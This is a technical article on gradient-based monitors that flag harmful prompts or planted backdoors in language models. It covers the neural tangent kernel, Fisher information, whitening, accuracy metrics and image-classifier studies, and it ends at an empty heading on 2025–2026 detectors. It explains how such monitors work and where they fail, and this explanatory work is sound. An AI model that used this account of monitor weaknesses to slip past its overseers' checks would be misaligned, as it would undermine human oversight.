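# Gradient-based monitors of model inputs and what the neural tangent kernel predicts about them

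## Parameter gradients, the neural tangent kernel and Fisher information

A gradient monitor classifies an input to a neural network using the gradient that the input produces with respect to the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The gradient measures how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to each weight would alter what the network computes for that input. Developers normally use gradients to train a model, but a monitor extracts a score from them and then discards them, leaving the model unchanged. Gradient monitors can flag harmful requests to language models. They can also help find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model during training and that a particular trigger sets off.

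A chatbot might receive the prompts "How do I copy the key to my front door?" and "How do I copy the key to my neighbour's front door without her noticing?" A gradient-based monitor appends the same short answer to each prompt, runs the model, and computes the derivative of the model's loss on that answer with respect to every weight. For a model with a billion weights, each prompt yields a billion derivatives, which together form its gradient. Given several hundred prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, a linear classifier can find a direction in this billion-dimensional space along which the two groups differ. The monitor scores a new prompt by how far its gradient lies along that direction and flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Some monitors use no harmful examples and instead measure how far a new gradient is from those of a trusted set of examples, on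 which the model behaves normally as far as anyone knows.

The obvious alternative to a gradient monitor is an activation probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that takes as input the intermediate values the model's layers compute while processing the prompt. Running a probe requires no differentiation and almost no extra compute, so a gradient monitor is worth using only if it catches something a probe misses or keeps working after further training has changed the model. Two mathematical objects are relevant to whether it can do either. The neural tangent kernel measures how similar the gradients of two inputs are, and the Fisher information matrix measures how much a small change to the weights in each direction affects the model's predictions.

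### Output gradients, loss gradients and stand-in labels

A network has P weights, collected in the vector θ, and produces C outputs f(x) on input x. In a classifier or a language model, these outputs are logits, raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities p. A language model has one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The parameter gradient of an input is the vector of derivatives of an output, or of the loss, with respect to θ. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of gradients for all C outputs, with C rows and P columns.

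Training uses the gradient of a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. In terms of logits this equals log Σₖ exp(fₖ) minus the logit of the correct answer. Its derivative with respect to logit k is therefore pₖ − 1 if k is the correct answer and pₖ otherwise. If y is the label vector, with a 1 at the correct answer and 0 elsewhere, the chain rule gives

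∇L(x) = J(x)ᵀ (p − y).

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) writes the training gradient for any loss as the transposed Jacobian times the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. This derivative is the error signal at the top of the network. Backpropagation carries an error signal down to each layer, where it is the derivative of the output or loss with respect to that layer's outputs. Multiplying this signal by the activation entering the layer gives the gradient of the layer's weights.

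The formula contains the correct answer y, which is part of the training data but does not come with a user's prompt. A monitor therefore has to use a stand-in label. *Deep Fishing* (Gordo, Gaidon and Perronnin, 2015), which used gradients of image networks as features for classifying new pictures, assigned equal probability to every class. For language models the stand-in can be a word; the detector GradSafe uses "Sure".

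The choice of label changes the gradient even when the prompt and the model stay the same. Suppose a model has two possible answers and gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1. With "Sure" as the label, p − y is (−0.1, 0.1). With "Sorry" it is (0.9, −0.9), which is nine times as long and points the other way, and with the uniform label it is (0.4, −0.4). The gradient is close to zero when the model already agrees with the stand-in label, so the length of a loss gradient partly reflects the output probability, which can be read directly from the model's output. With a realistic vocabulary, the label also determines which combination of the Jacobian's rows the monitor uses.

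Output gradients can be computed without a label. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) chose them in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* because a similarity measure built on the loss cannot be computed for unlabelled data. Using output gradients still requires choosing which output, or which combination of outputs, to differentiate.

### The empirical neural tangent kernel

A kernel, in machine learning, is a function that takes two inputs and returns a measure of their similarity. The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018 to study very wide networks, uses the inner product of the two inputs' output gradients. Computed on an actual finite network it goes by the name of empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK. For outputs i and j, Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, writes it as a sum over all weights μ:

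Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) = Σ_μ (∂fᵢ(x)/∂θ_μ)(∂fⱼ(x′)/∂θ_μ).

The smallest two-layer network is f(x) = v·w·x, where the lower weight w multiplies the input and the upper weight v multiplies the result. Let v = 2 and w = 3. The derivative with respect to v is w·x and with respect to w is v·x, so input 1 has the gradient (3, 2) and input 2 has the gradient (6, 4). Their inner product is 3·6 + 2·4 = 26, of which the upper weight contributes 18 and the lower weight 8. The eNTK always splits into a sum over layers in this way, so a monitor can use only the layers that seem useful.

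For this network the kernel has the general form (v² + w²)·x·x′. It depends on the weights, and so it changes when they do.

For N inputs and C outputs, the full eNTK is an N·C × N·C matrix. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2023), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, put its memory use on the order of (N·C)² and its computation at up to (N·C)³. For a thousand prompts and the small language model Gemma-3-270M, which has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, the matrix would have about 7 × 10¹⁶ entries. In practice, researchers therefore use reduced versions. The simplest keeps one output. Another uses the gradient of the sum of all the logits, and Mohamadi and colleagues proved that the resulting kernel converges to the true eNTK for a network at initialization. Engel and colleagues add up the kernels of the separate classes and divide by the lengths of the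 gradients, so that every input has similarity 1 with itself. They also compress each gradient to 10,240 numbers by random projection.

An eigenvector of the eNTK on a dataset assigns one number to each input, and an eNTK feature is such an eigenvector used as a score. On the toy network's two inputs, the eNTK is the matrix 13 × ((1, 2), (2, 4)). Its only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is proportional to (1, 2), with eigenvalue 65. This feature measures the size of the input. Lin extends a feature ψ to inputs outside the dataset by the rule score(x) = Σᵢ ψ(xᵢ) K(xᵢ, x). This rule has the same form as a gradient monitor's score, except that its coefficients come from the geometry of the data rather than from human labels.

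### Two readings of a gradient classifier

Let g(x) be the gradient of one chosen output, and let a monitor score inputs by s(x) = a·g(x) + b, where a and b are what it learns from labelled examples x₁, …, xₙ. Start a at zero and train by gradient descent. The derivative of the monitor's own loss on example i with respect to a points along g(xᵢ), so each step adds to a some multiple of the training gradients. A penalty on the length of a, if there is one, only shrinks it. At the end of training a is still a weighted sum of training gradients, a = Σᵢ αᵢ g(xᵢ). Putting this into the score gives

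s(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ g(xᵢ)·g(x) + b = Σᵢ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b.

A linear classifier on output gradients is therefore a kernel machine, a weighted sum of similarities to training examples, with the eNTK as its kernel. It can separate harmful from harmless prompts only to the extent that their eNTK similarities to the training examples differ. If the monitor uses loss gradients, the same substitution gives the kernel (p − y)ᵀ K(x, x′) (p′ − y′), where K(x, x′) is the C-by-C block for the two inputs. Under this kernel, two prompts are similar only if their output gradients overlap and the model's errors on the stand-in label also match.

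Each term αᵢK(xᵢ, x) in the sum is one training example's contribution to the score. Engel and colleagues use such terms to attribute an image classifier's decisions to its training data. A monitor's developers could use them in the same way to find the known harmful prompts that contributed most to a flag.

The second reading starts from the fact that a has as many entries as the model has weights. One can therefore add a small multiple of it to the weights and see what happens. To first order,

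f(x; θ + εa) ≈ f(x; θ) + ε a·g(x),

and apart from the constant b, the last factor is the monitor's score. The score of an input is the rate at which the model's output on that input would change if someone nudged the weights along the classifier's direction. Mu, Liang and Li (2020), in *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning*, used the identity to argue that a linear model on gradients approximates fine-tuning.

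We can check both readings on the toy network. Let input 1 be the harmless example with coefficient −1 and input 2 the harmful one with coefficient +1. Then a = (6, 4) − (3, 2) = (3, 2). A new input, 3, has gradient (9, 6), so its score is 3·9 + 2·6 = 39. Using the kernel gives the same score, −K(1, 3) + K(2, 3) = −39 + 78 = 39. Changing the weights by 0.01a, to v = 2.03 and w = 3.02, raises the output on input 3 from 18 to 18.3918. The predicted rise was 0.39, and the remaining 0.0018 is the second-order term that the approximation omits.

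For a monitor with the stand-in label "Sure", a high score means that moving the weights along a would raise the loss on "Sure", making that answer less likely. A direction that scores harmful prompts high and harmless ones low is therefore a candidate safety update. To first order, it would make the model less inclined to comply with harmful prompts than with harmless ones. A linear gradient monitor cannot tell two kinds of prompt apart if no single small weight update would affect them differently.

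The nudge also lets the score be computed with less compute. Mu and colleagues obtain the product a·g(x) by forward-mode differentiation, which tracks the effect of the nudge through the layers during the ordinary forward pass. A deployed linear monitor with a fixed a therefore doesn't need to compute the full gradient, but it must store a, which has one entry for each weight the monitor covers.

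### The lazy regime

Both readings hold for any differentiable network at fixed weights, however it was trained. The theory of the neural tangent kernel also predicts what the network learns, but only under strong assumptions.

Replace the network by its first-order expansion around the starting weights, f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + J₀(x)(θ − θ₀), and train it on squared error with very small steps. Let X be the training inputs, Y their targets, η the learning rate and t the training time. The closed-form solution of Lee and colleagues is then

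fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηK(X,X)t)) (Y − f₀(X)).

After long training the exponential term vanishes, leaving f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)). The network's output on a new input x is its initial output plus a correction that spreads the initial training errors to x according to the similarity of gradients. Lin gives the version without the f₀ terms, which applies when the initial outputs are zero. At time t, the error along an eNTK eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is e^(−ηλt) times its initial size, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues quickly and may never learn those with tiny ones.

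The formula is accurate for the real network in the lazy regime, where the weights move so little during training that the kernel stays nearly constant. Lee and colleagues proved that sufficiently wide networks trained below a critical learning rate are in this regime. With hidden layers of width n, the trajectory stays within a distance of order 1/√n of the linearized one. In their experiment with three-hidden-layer networks and 128 images of handwritten digits, the change in the kernel shrank even faster with width, at a rate close to 1/n.

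Width is only one way of getting there. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, trace laziness to scale, and for squared error they give a criterion that applies to any model. Training is lazy when

κ = ‖f₀ − Y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

is far below 1. Here Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, so κ compares the distance the outputs still have to travel, and the curvature they meet on the way, with the slope. For the toy network trained on input 1 alone, ‖Df‖² is 13 and ‖D²f‖ is 1, and κ is the distance between the target and the present output of 6, divided by 13. A target of 7.36 gives κ = 0.10. A step of 0.1 along the gradient (3, 2) reaches that target exactly, at v = 2.3 and w = 3.2, and turns the gradient into (3.2, 2.3), a change of 10% of its length. The kernel value for inputs 1 and 2 rises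 from 26 to about 31. With a target of 60, κ would exceed 4 and the linear picture would be worthless. The criterion is sufficient and not necessary, but it makes plain why a model that already does nearly what the new training data demand may stay close to lazy while the same model, trained from scratch, does not.

Lazy training alone does not guarantee that regression with a network's kernel approximates the trained network. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) lists two further conditions: the kernel's eigenvalues must decay rapidly, and the training labels must align with the dominant eigenvectors. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) gives a result that appears to need none of these conditions: a network trained with tiny steps computes a weighted sum over training examples of a path kernel, which is the tangent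 kernel added up along the path the network's weights took during training. This result is of little help to a monitor because the coefficient on each training example is itself an average that involves the tangent kernel with the new input, so it varies from input to input. Whoever runs a monitor also usually has the network's final weights but no record of the path.

Trained language models do not in general meet the lazy conditions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, found that after 5,000 steps of pretraining, the weights and hidden states of 124-million-parameter GPT models had moved far from their starting points. Lin, who uses the eNTK to look for features in trained models, writes that "realistic models are usually not in this regime" and treats the theory as motivation for an experiment. Chizat and colleagues found that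 convolutional networks for image recognition performed worse when forced to train lazily, which suggests that good networks perform well partly because their kernel changes during training. Fine-tuning can come closer to the lazy conditions. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), reinforcement learning left the eNTK of a three-billion-parameter model almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning altered it much more.

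Lazy training matters for a monitor mainly because it would guarantee that the monitor keeps working after further training. If the output gradients stay the same, a stored direction a gives every input the same score as before. A constant kernel alone is a slightly weaker condition, because all the gradients could rotate together, which would preserve their inner products with each other but change their inner products with a. Recomputing the gradients of the training examples at the new weights and keeping the coefficients αᵢ would then restore the original scores.

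### The Fisher information matrix

The eNTK compares inputs with one another. The Fisher information matrix arranges the same gradients by weight. It is the average outer product of log-likelihood gradients,

F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ],

with x drawn from the data and y drawn from the model's own predictions. If the weights move by a small step δ, the model's predictions change by about ½ δᵀFδ, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance-like quantity between probability distributions. An eigenvector of F with a large eigenvalue is thus a direction in which a small step changes the predictions a great deal. Along one with eigenvalue zero, the weights can drift without any first-order effect.

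For a softmax model the log-likelihood gradient is J(x)ᵀ(y − p). Averaging the outer product of y − p over answers drawn from p gives the matrix Q = diag(p) − ppᵀ, which for each input records how undecided the model is between its outputs. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, accordingly write the Fisher matrix on N inputs as

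F = (1/N) JᵀQJ,

where J now stacks the Jacobians of all inputs and Q has one block for each. *Fast Adaptation with Linearized Neural Networks* (2021) gives the corresponding form for general losses.

To relate the Fisher matrix to the eNTK, let A = Q^(1/2)J/√N, so that F = AᵀA. The reversed product, AAᵀ = (1/N) Q^(1/2) JJᵀ Q^(1/2), is the eNTK divided by N, with its outputs weighted by Q. If AᵀAu = λu with λ not zero, then multiplying both sides by A gives AAᵀ(Au) = λ(Au), so λ is also an eigenvalue of AAᵀ. The same argument in reverse gives the converse, so the two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues. For regression with unit noise, Q is the identity, and AAᵀ is the plain eNTK divided by N. On inputs 1 and 2, the toy network has the Fisher matrix ((22.5, 15), (15, 10)), with eigenvalues 32.5 and 0. These are the eNTK's eigenvalues, 65 and 0, divided by N = 2. The Fisher matrix's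 zero eigenvalue belongs to the weight direction (2, −3), in which v grows and w shrinks while their product stays constant to first order.

Karakida and colleagues worked out how these eigenvalues behave in wide networks with random weights. As the width M grows, the average eigenvalue falls as 1/M while the largest grows in proportion to M, and a network with C outputs has C such outliers. In the regression case, they found that the outlying directions are the average gradients of the C outputs. This is a problem for a plain gradient monitor, because the largest component of a typical gradient is then shared by all inputs and is little help in identifying which input is harmful. Subtracting the average output removes the outliers in their analysis, and the equivalent step for a monitor is to subtract the mean gradient before classifying.

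Even in the lazy regime, a monitor's loss-gradient scores can drift while the eNTK stays constant, because the loss gradient contains p − y, which changes with the model's output probabilities. The factor Q changes with them too. When Karakida and colleagues trained a three-layer network of width 2,000 with cross-entropy, the largest eigenvalue of the unweighted matrix stayed constant, as the theory predicts, but that of the softmax version fell towards zero because the model became more confident in its answers.

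### The Fisher kernel and whitening

Classifying inputs by gradients is older than deep learning. Jaakkola and Haussler (1998), in *Exploiting generative models in discriminative classifiers*, began with a generative model, one that assigns a probability P(x) to the input itself, and took the gradient U(x) = ∇log P(x) as a description of x. They compared two inputs by

K(x, x′) = U(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ U(x′),

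which is the Fisher kernel. No stand-in label is necessary, since the model predicts the input and the input is known. A language model is generative in this sense too, and the gradient of a prompt's own log-likelihood would serve as a label-free alternative to the gradient on "Sure".

One of their experiments tried to distinguish true splice sites in worm DNA, the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches, from 7,321 lookalikes. They deliberately used the worst possible generative model, which gave every 25-letter sequence the same probability. A classifier trained on its gradients still beat two better generative models used on their own. The gradients record which letter is at each position, so the classifier received the full sequence and learned the distinction from labelled data. Good results from a gradient classifier therefore don't prove that the underlying model represented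 the property in question.

The F⁻¹ in the Fisher kernel whitens the gradients, meaning that it rescales them so that directions with large typical gradients count for less. Whitening can also use the inverse of the closely related Hessian. For example, suppose two inputs have the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1). The Fisher matrix, which is the average outer product of these gradients, is diagonal with eigenvalues 100 and 1. Without whitening, the two gradients are almost identical by cosine similarity, which is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98.

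Whitening with a damping constant of 1 divides each direction's contribution by its eigenvalue plus 1. The inner product becomes 100/101 − 1/2 = 0.49, each squared length becomes 100/101 + 1/2 = 1.49, and the cosine falls to 0.33. Without damping the cosine would be zero, and with a damping constant of 100 it would be back at 0.96. Plain and whitened monitors therefore depend on opposite ends of the spectrum. Whitening hides a difference between harmful and harmless prompts if it lies in a direction where gradients are generally large, and reveals it if it lies where they are generally small. Lin makes the related point that influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects a prediction, contain an inverse Hessian that suppresses the same directions that dominate the top eNTK features.

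Damping keeps the inversion stable, and its constant determines how much of the spectrum is whitened. The softmax probabilities sum to one, so raising all logits equally doesn't change them, and Q has a zero eigenvalue for every input. *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent* (2020) points out that a naive inversion therefore explodes. A model with more weights than the data can determine has many further directions with no measured variation. Damping scales those directions equally, as in a plain monitor, and whitens only those whose eigenvalues are well above the constant. A monitor's results may therefore depend heavily on the constant.

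The choice between plain and whitened gradients matters less as the amount of labelled data grows. Jaakkola and Haussler showed that the matrix in the middle of such a kernel acts as a prior over the classifier's weights, encoding which directions are likely to be useful before any examples are seen. With unlimited data the prior stops mattering, and they offered the unwhitened inner product as a suitable substitute, which they used for protein models with several thousand parameters. Gordo and colleagues also note that users of the Fisher kernel mostly replace F with the identity. But when a monitor has a few dozen examples and a billion weights, the choice can determine what it detects.

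### Measures of a monitor's accuracy

Three measures are commonly used to judge how well a monitor's score separates harmful inputs (the positives) from harmless ones. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are harmful) against recall (the share of harmful inputs that the monitor flags), and it depends on how common harmful inputs are. TPR at 1% FPR, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, is the share of harmful inputs that the monitor flags at the threshold where it also flags 1% of harmless ones.

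The three metrics can disagree badly. Suppose every harmful prompt scores above 95% of the harmless prompts and below the other 5%. The AUROC is a high 0.95, but the TPR at 1% FPR is zero. Precision also falls sharply when harmful prompts are rare. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 99% on a test set that is half harmful. Among a million prompts of which a thousand are harmful, the same monitor flags 900 harmful prompts and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct.

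## Image classifiers and what gradients add to activations

Researchers have used the gradients of image classifiers as features since at least 2015, and some have compared this approach with gradient-free methods. Image classifiers are therefore a good test case for what a gradient monitor can extract that an activation probe would miss. Much of the difference follows from the algebra of a single layer.

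### The gradient of a weight matrix

Suppose a layer takes in the activation vector h and computes z = Wh. Let ℓ be the output or loss that the monitor differentiates, and let δ be the error signal, the vector of derivatives ∂ℓ/∂zᵢ. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects ℓ only through zᵢ, and zᵢ changes by hⱼ for each unit of change in Wᵢⱼ. The derivative with respect to Wᵢⱼ is therefore δᵢhⱼ, and for the whole matrix

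∇_W ℓ = δhᵀ.

This is an outer product: each entry of the error signal times each entry of the activation. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, but only 8,192 numbers determine its gradient on any one input. For a second input with activation h′ and error signal δ′, the inner product of the two gradients is

Σᵢⱼ δᵢhⱼδ′ᵢh′ⱼ = (h·h′)(δ·δ′).

A layer's contribution to the eNTK is thus the similarity between two inputs' activations, which a linear activation probe also relies on, multiplied by the similarity between their error signals. Gordo and colleagues derived this product to avoid writing out the gradients, which can contain 36 million numbers per picture for a single layer of the image network AlexNet. Cosine similarities multiply in the same way. If two inputs' activations have a cosine of 0.9 and their error signals have a cosine of 0.2, their gradients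 have a cosine of 0.18.

We can check this on the toy network f(x) = v·w·x, with v = 2 and w = 3. For inputs 1 and 2, the lower weight w has activations 1 and 2 and an error signal of 2 both times, so it contributes (1·2)(2·2) = 8 to the kernel. The upper weight v has activations 3 and 6 and an error signal of 1 both times, so it contributes (3·6)(1·1) = 18. The sum is 26, which matches the kernel value found earlier.

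A language model applies the same matrix W at every token position t, so each weight affects ℓ through all the positions at once. The gradient is then a sum, and the kernel a double sum:

∇_W ℓ = Σₜ δₜhₜᵀ,

K_W(x, x′) = Σₜ Σₛ (hₜ·h′ₛ)(δₜ·δ′ₛ).

The kernel compares every token of one prompt with every token of the other and weights each comparison by the similarity of the two tokens' error signals. If the error signal were the same vector everywhere, all comparisons would count equally, and the kernel would compare only the summed activations of the two prompts. The same formula applies to convolutional layers, which reuse their weights across an image, with image patches in place of tokens.

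When the error signals differ between positions, the gradient also records which activation went with which signal. Take two prompts of two tokens each, both with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). The error signals are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first prompt, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the second. The prompts have the same summed activations and the same summed error signals, but their gradients are the matrices ((1, 0), (0, 1)) and ((0, 1), (1, 0)), whose inner product is zero. A linear classifier on the gradients can therefore separate two prompts that a probe on averaged activations cannot distinguish.

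### The last layer and the layers below it

The final layer of a classifier computes each logit as fₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ, where h is the vector of activations entering the layer. If the monitor always differentiates the same logit, the error signal is 1 for that logit and 0 for the others, whatever the input. The gradient with respect to the weights then has h in one row and zeros elsewhere, and the kernel between two inputs with activations h and h′ is h·h′. A linear probe on this gradient is therefore equivalent to a linear probe on h, and the backward pass adds no information.

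The loss gradient at the last layer is (p − y)hᵀ, the model's error on the stand-in label times the activation h. A linear classifier on these products can detect combinations that a linear probe on h would miss, such as a high value of one activation together with a high probability for one class. But h and p are both available after an ordinary forward pass, and p is a function of h, so a nonlinear probe on h could learn the same combinations.

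Below the output layer, the error signal can vary between inputs even for a fixed output. Many image networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. In the last hidden layer, the error signal at a unit is the weight from that unit to the chosen logit if the unit is on, and zero if it is off. The error-signal similarity of two inputs is therefore the sum of the squared output weights of the units that are on for both. Suppose three hidden units have output weights 2, 1 and 1. Two inputs that share only the first unit as an active unit have an error-signal similarity of 4, and two that share only the third have a similarity of 1. The gradient kernel multiplies the similarity of the activations entering the layer by this sum, so shared active units with larger output weights count more. In a network with no nonlinearities, the error signal would be constant,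 and a gradient probe on any layer would reduce to an activation probe.

Even in a nonlinear network, the gradient contains no information that the activations lack. In a feed-forward network with fixed weights and a fixed stand-in label, the activations entering a layer determine all later computation, including the error signal propagated back to that layer. Gradients can only make this information easier to use with a linear classifier. They can also combine information from several layers, since the eNTK is a sum over layers, but a probe can do the same if its developer concatenates those layers' activations. A fair test of gradients therefore compares them with activations from the same layers, and ideally also with a nonlinear classifier on those activations.

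### Gradients as features for new tasks

Gordo and colleagues ran part of this test. They took AlexNet and the much deeper VGG16, which others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used them to extract features from Pascal VOC 2007 and 2012. These two datasets contain 9,963 and 22,531 pictures of objects from 20 categories. For each picture, they computed the loss gradient under a uniform label and gave it to a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, using the product kernel above. They measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), roughly the AUPRC averaged over the 20 categories. The table compares the gradient of the second fully connected layer with the combined activations entering and leaving that layer, and with the best single layer of activations.

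| Network and dataset | Best single layer of activations | Activations entering and leaving the layer | Gradient of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, VOC 2007 | 79.4 | 79.1 | 80.9 |
| AlexNet, VOC 2012 | 74.9 | 74.3 | 76.3 |
| VGG16, VOC 2007 | 89.4 | 89.5 | 90.0 |
| VGG16, VOC 2012 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 85.2 |

The gain was small but consistent. With AlexNet on VOC 2007, the gradient did better than the activations on 18 of the 20 categories. Joining the activations of two layers barely improved results, so the gain did not come simply from using more layers. It shrank from about 1.5 points to about 0.5 with the stronger network. At the last layer it disappeared, and for VGG16 on VOC 2007 the gradient scored 88.2, below the activations. Gordo and colleagues think this happened because the error signal at that layer depends entirely on the output probabilities, which saturate. All their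 activation baselines used a linear kernel, so their experiment cannot rule out that a product of two activation similarities would have done as well as the product of an activation similarity and an error-signal similarity.

Mu and colleagues found larger gains with a different design. They first trained a linear classifier on a network's final activations. Next, they differentiated the classifier's outputs with respect to the weights of the network's top convolutional layer or block, and trained a second linear model on the activations and these gradients together. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they started from a network trained without labels as part of an image generator. Accuracy was 62.9% with activations alone, 70.1% with gradients alone and 70.5% with both. Fine-tuning the same layer reached 71.8%, so the linear model with both inputs achieved most of fine-tuning's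 gain over activations alone.

The gains were smaller for networks trained on ImageNet labels. The mAP rose from 83.6 to 85.0 on VOC 2007 and from 63.0 to 66.5 on COCO, a larger set of everyday scenes. Both results beat fine-tuning. In a third setting, with a network trained to reassemble scrambled images, the gradients alone (57.7) were no better than the activations alone (57.8), but the combination reached 61.7.

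An ablation on CIFAR-10 shows where the improvement came from. Mu and colleagues kept the activation features and replaced some of the weights used to compute the gradients with random ones. With every weight random, the combined model scored 62.8%, the same as activations alone, so the extra parameters did not help by themselves. With trained lower layers but a random top layer and random classifier weights, it scored 63.7%. Restoring the trained top layer while leaving the classifier weights random raised the score to 69.8%. The activations entering the top layer are the same in the last two cases, and the top layer's weights affect its gradient only through the error signal, via the nonlinearity above it. Most of the gain on this dataset therefore depended on an error signal from a trained layer. A probe trained directly on the activations from the layer below, which the baseline lacked,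 would have tested their contribution more cleanly.

Both studies trained classifiers on thousands of labelled pictures, more than the developers of a monitor often have. On VOC 2007, where both used networks trained on ImageNet, gradients added no more than about 1.5 points to the best activations in either study. A monitor for a capable language model would also start from strong activations, so the seven-point gain on CIFAR-10 is probably a poor guide to how much gradients would help it.

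### GradNorm

Most later work on gradients in image classifiers has concerned out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means flagging inputs unlike a model's training data, such as a photograph of a cat sent to a network that reads handwritten digits. Developers rarely have examples of the inputs they want to flag, so most detectors use a fixed formula instead of the trained classifier that a supervised monitor would use.

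The best-known gradient formula is GradNorm, which Huang, Geng and Li (2021) introduced in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. It computes the loss gradient under a uniform label and adds up the absolute values of its entries. A familiar image should get a high score, because the network's confident prediction is far from uniform. Lee and AlRegib had earlier used nearly the same gradient but expected the opposite, that unfamiliar images would require larger changes to the weights.

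Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a network trained on ImageNet, with four sets of unfamiliar images showing plants and animals, scenes, places and textures. GradNorm's average AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.827 for the energy score (the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits), which was the best score based on outputs alone. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, GradNorm also accepted 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 71.0% for the energy score.

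GradNorm worked best on the last layer. The gradient of the network's first block gave an AUROC of 0.764, and that of all the weights together gave 0.811. On the last layer the gradient is (p − u)hᵀ, where u is the uniform distribution over C classes, and the absolute values of an outer product add up to a product of two sums:

GradNorm(x) = (Σⱼ |hⱼ|) · (Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|).

The first factor is the size of the activation, and the second is the distance of the prediction from uniform.

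Suppose a classifier has four classes and three activations. A familiar image produces activations h = (2, 0, 1) and probabilities p = (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). The absolute values of h sum to 3, which is the activation's size. Subtracting 0.25 from each probability leaves (0.60, −0.20, −0.20, −0.20), whose absolute values sum to 1.2, so the score is 3 × 1.2 = 3.6. Summing the absolute values of the gradient's twelve entries gives the same result. The first row is (1.2, 0, 0.6) and each of the other three is (−0.4, 0, −0.2), so the total is 1.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.6. An unfamiliar image produces h = (1, 0, 0.5) and p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Its activation has size 1.5 and its distance from uniform is 0.4, so its score is 0.6, and multiplying these two numbers gives the score for either image without a backward pass.

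Huang and colleagues derived this factorisation themselves and used it to argue that the gradient is informative because it combines information from the activations and the outputs. On their benchmark, the activation factor alone had an AUROC of 0.747 and the output factor alone 0.817, compared with 0.863 for their product.

### The same scores without gradients

The factorisation also supports the opposite conclusion, drawn by Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* They tested classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10, using the other two datasets in turn as unfamiliar inputs for each classifier. Across the six pairs, GradNorm averaged an AUROC of 0.906 on the last layer and 0.892 on all layers. Its output factor alone, with no gradient and no activation norm, averaged 0.935.

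They also built a gradient score, ExGrad, which averages the size of the gradient over labels drawn from the model's predictions. On the last layer, it also factorises into the activation norm and Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), up to a constant. The output factor alone again did slightly better than the full score, with 0.933 against 0.925.

The ranking changed on the ImageNet benchmark, as the averages in the table show.

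| Score | Uses a gradient? | Six small pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from uniform | No | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| Energy | No | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| GradNorm (last layer) | In name only | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| ExGrad (last layer) | In name only | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| Activation norm × energy | No | 0.896 | 0.879 |

On ImageNet, the output factor alone performed worse than GradNorm, so the activation norm was useful there. Igoe and colleagues suggest that larger networks are more often overconfident on unfamiliar images, which makes their output probabilities less reliable. But the product of the activation norm and the energy score, which is not a gradient method, beat GradNorm on all four sets of unfamiliar images. With a different norm, the product reached 0.917, although the researchers note that they chose that norm using the test data.

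The gap between GradNorm and its output factor varies a lot across the six small pairs. GradNorm was well ahead when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar images were house numbers (0.995 against 0.948), but well behind when the network was trained on house numbers and the unfamiliar images were digits (0.735 against 0.811). With so much variation across only six pairs, a three-point difference between the averages is not strong evidence that one score is better in general. The case against the gradient rests more on the algebra, which is exact, and on the ImageNet result.

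Igoe and colleagues also tested the idea behind Lee and AlRegib's method, that an unfamiliar image produces large gradients because the network would have to learn new features to handle it. They objected that a network can fit one image with a uniform label without learning anything about images in general, so they added a training image from each class to the loss to make this shortcut harder. If the gradients reflected missing features, those of the whole network should have been more informative than those of the last layer. Instead, the whole network's gradients had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.925 for the last layer's.

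Together these results refute the claim that GradNorm and similar scores owe their accuracy to the gradient, but they leave open whether the gradient helps monitors that use its direction. Summing absolute values reduces millions of numbers to one, so two inputs whose gradients point in opposite directions can get the same score. Linear classifiers trained on labelled gradients, like those of Gordo and colleagues and Mu and colleagues, learn which directions matter. Igoe and colleagues accept that gradients may contain useful information for OOD detection. They doubt only that the methods they examined extract any that can't be obtained more easily another way. A convincing test of a supervised monitor would have to use layers below the last, where the error signal for a fixed output can vary.

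### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

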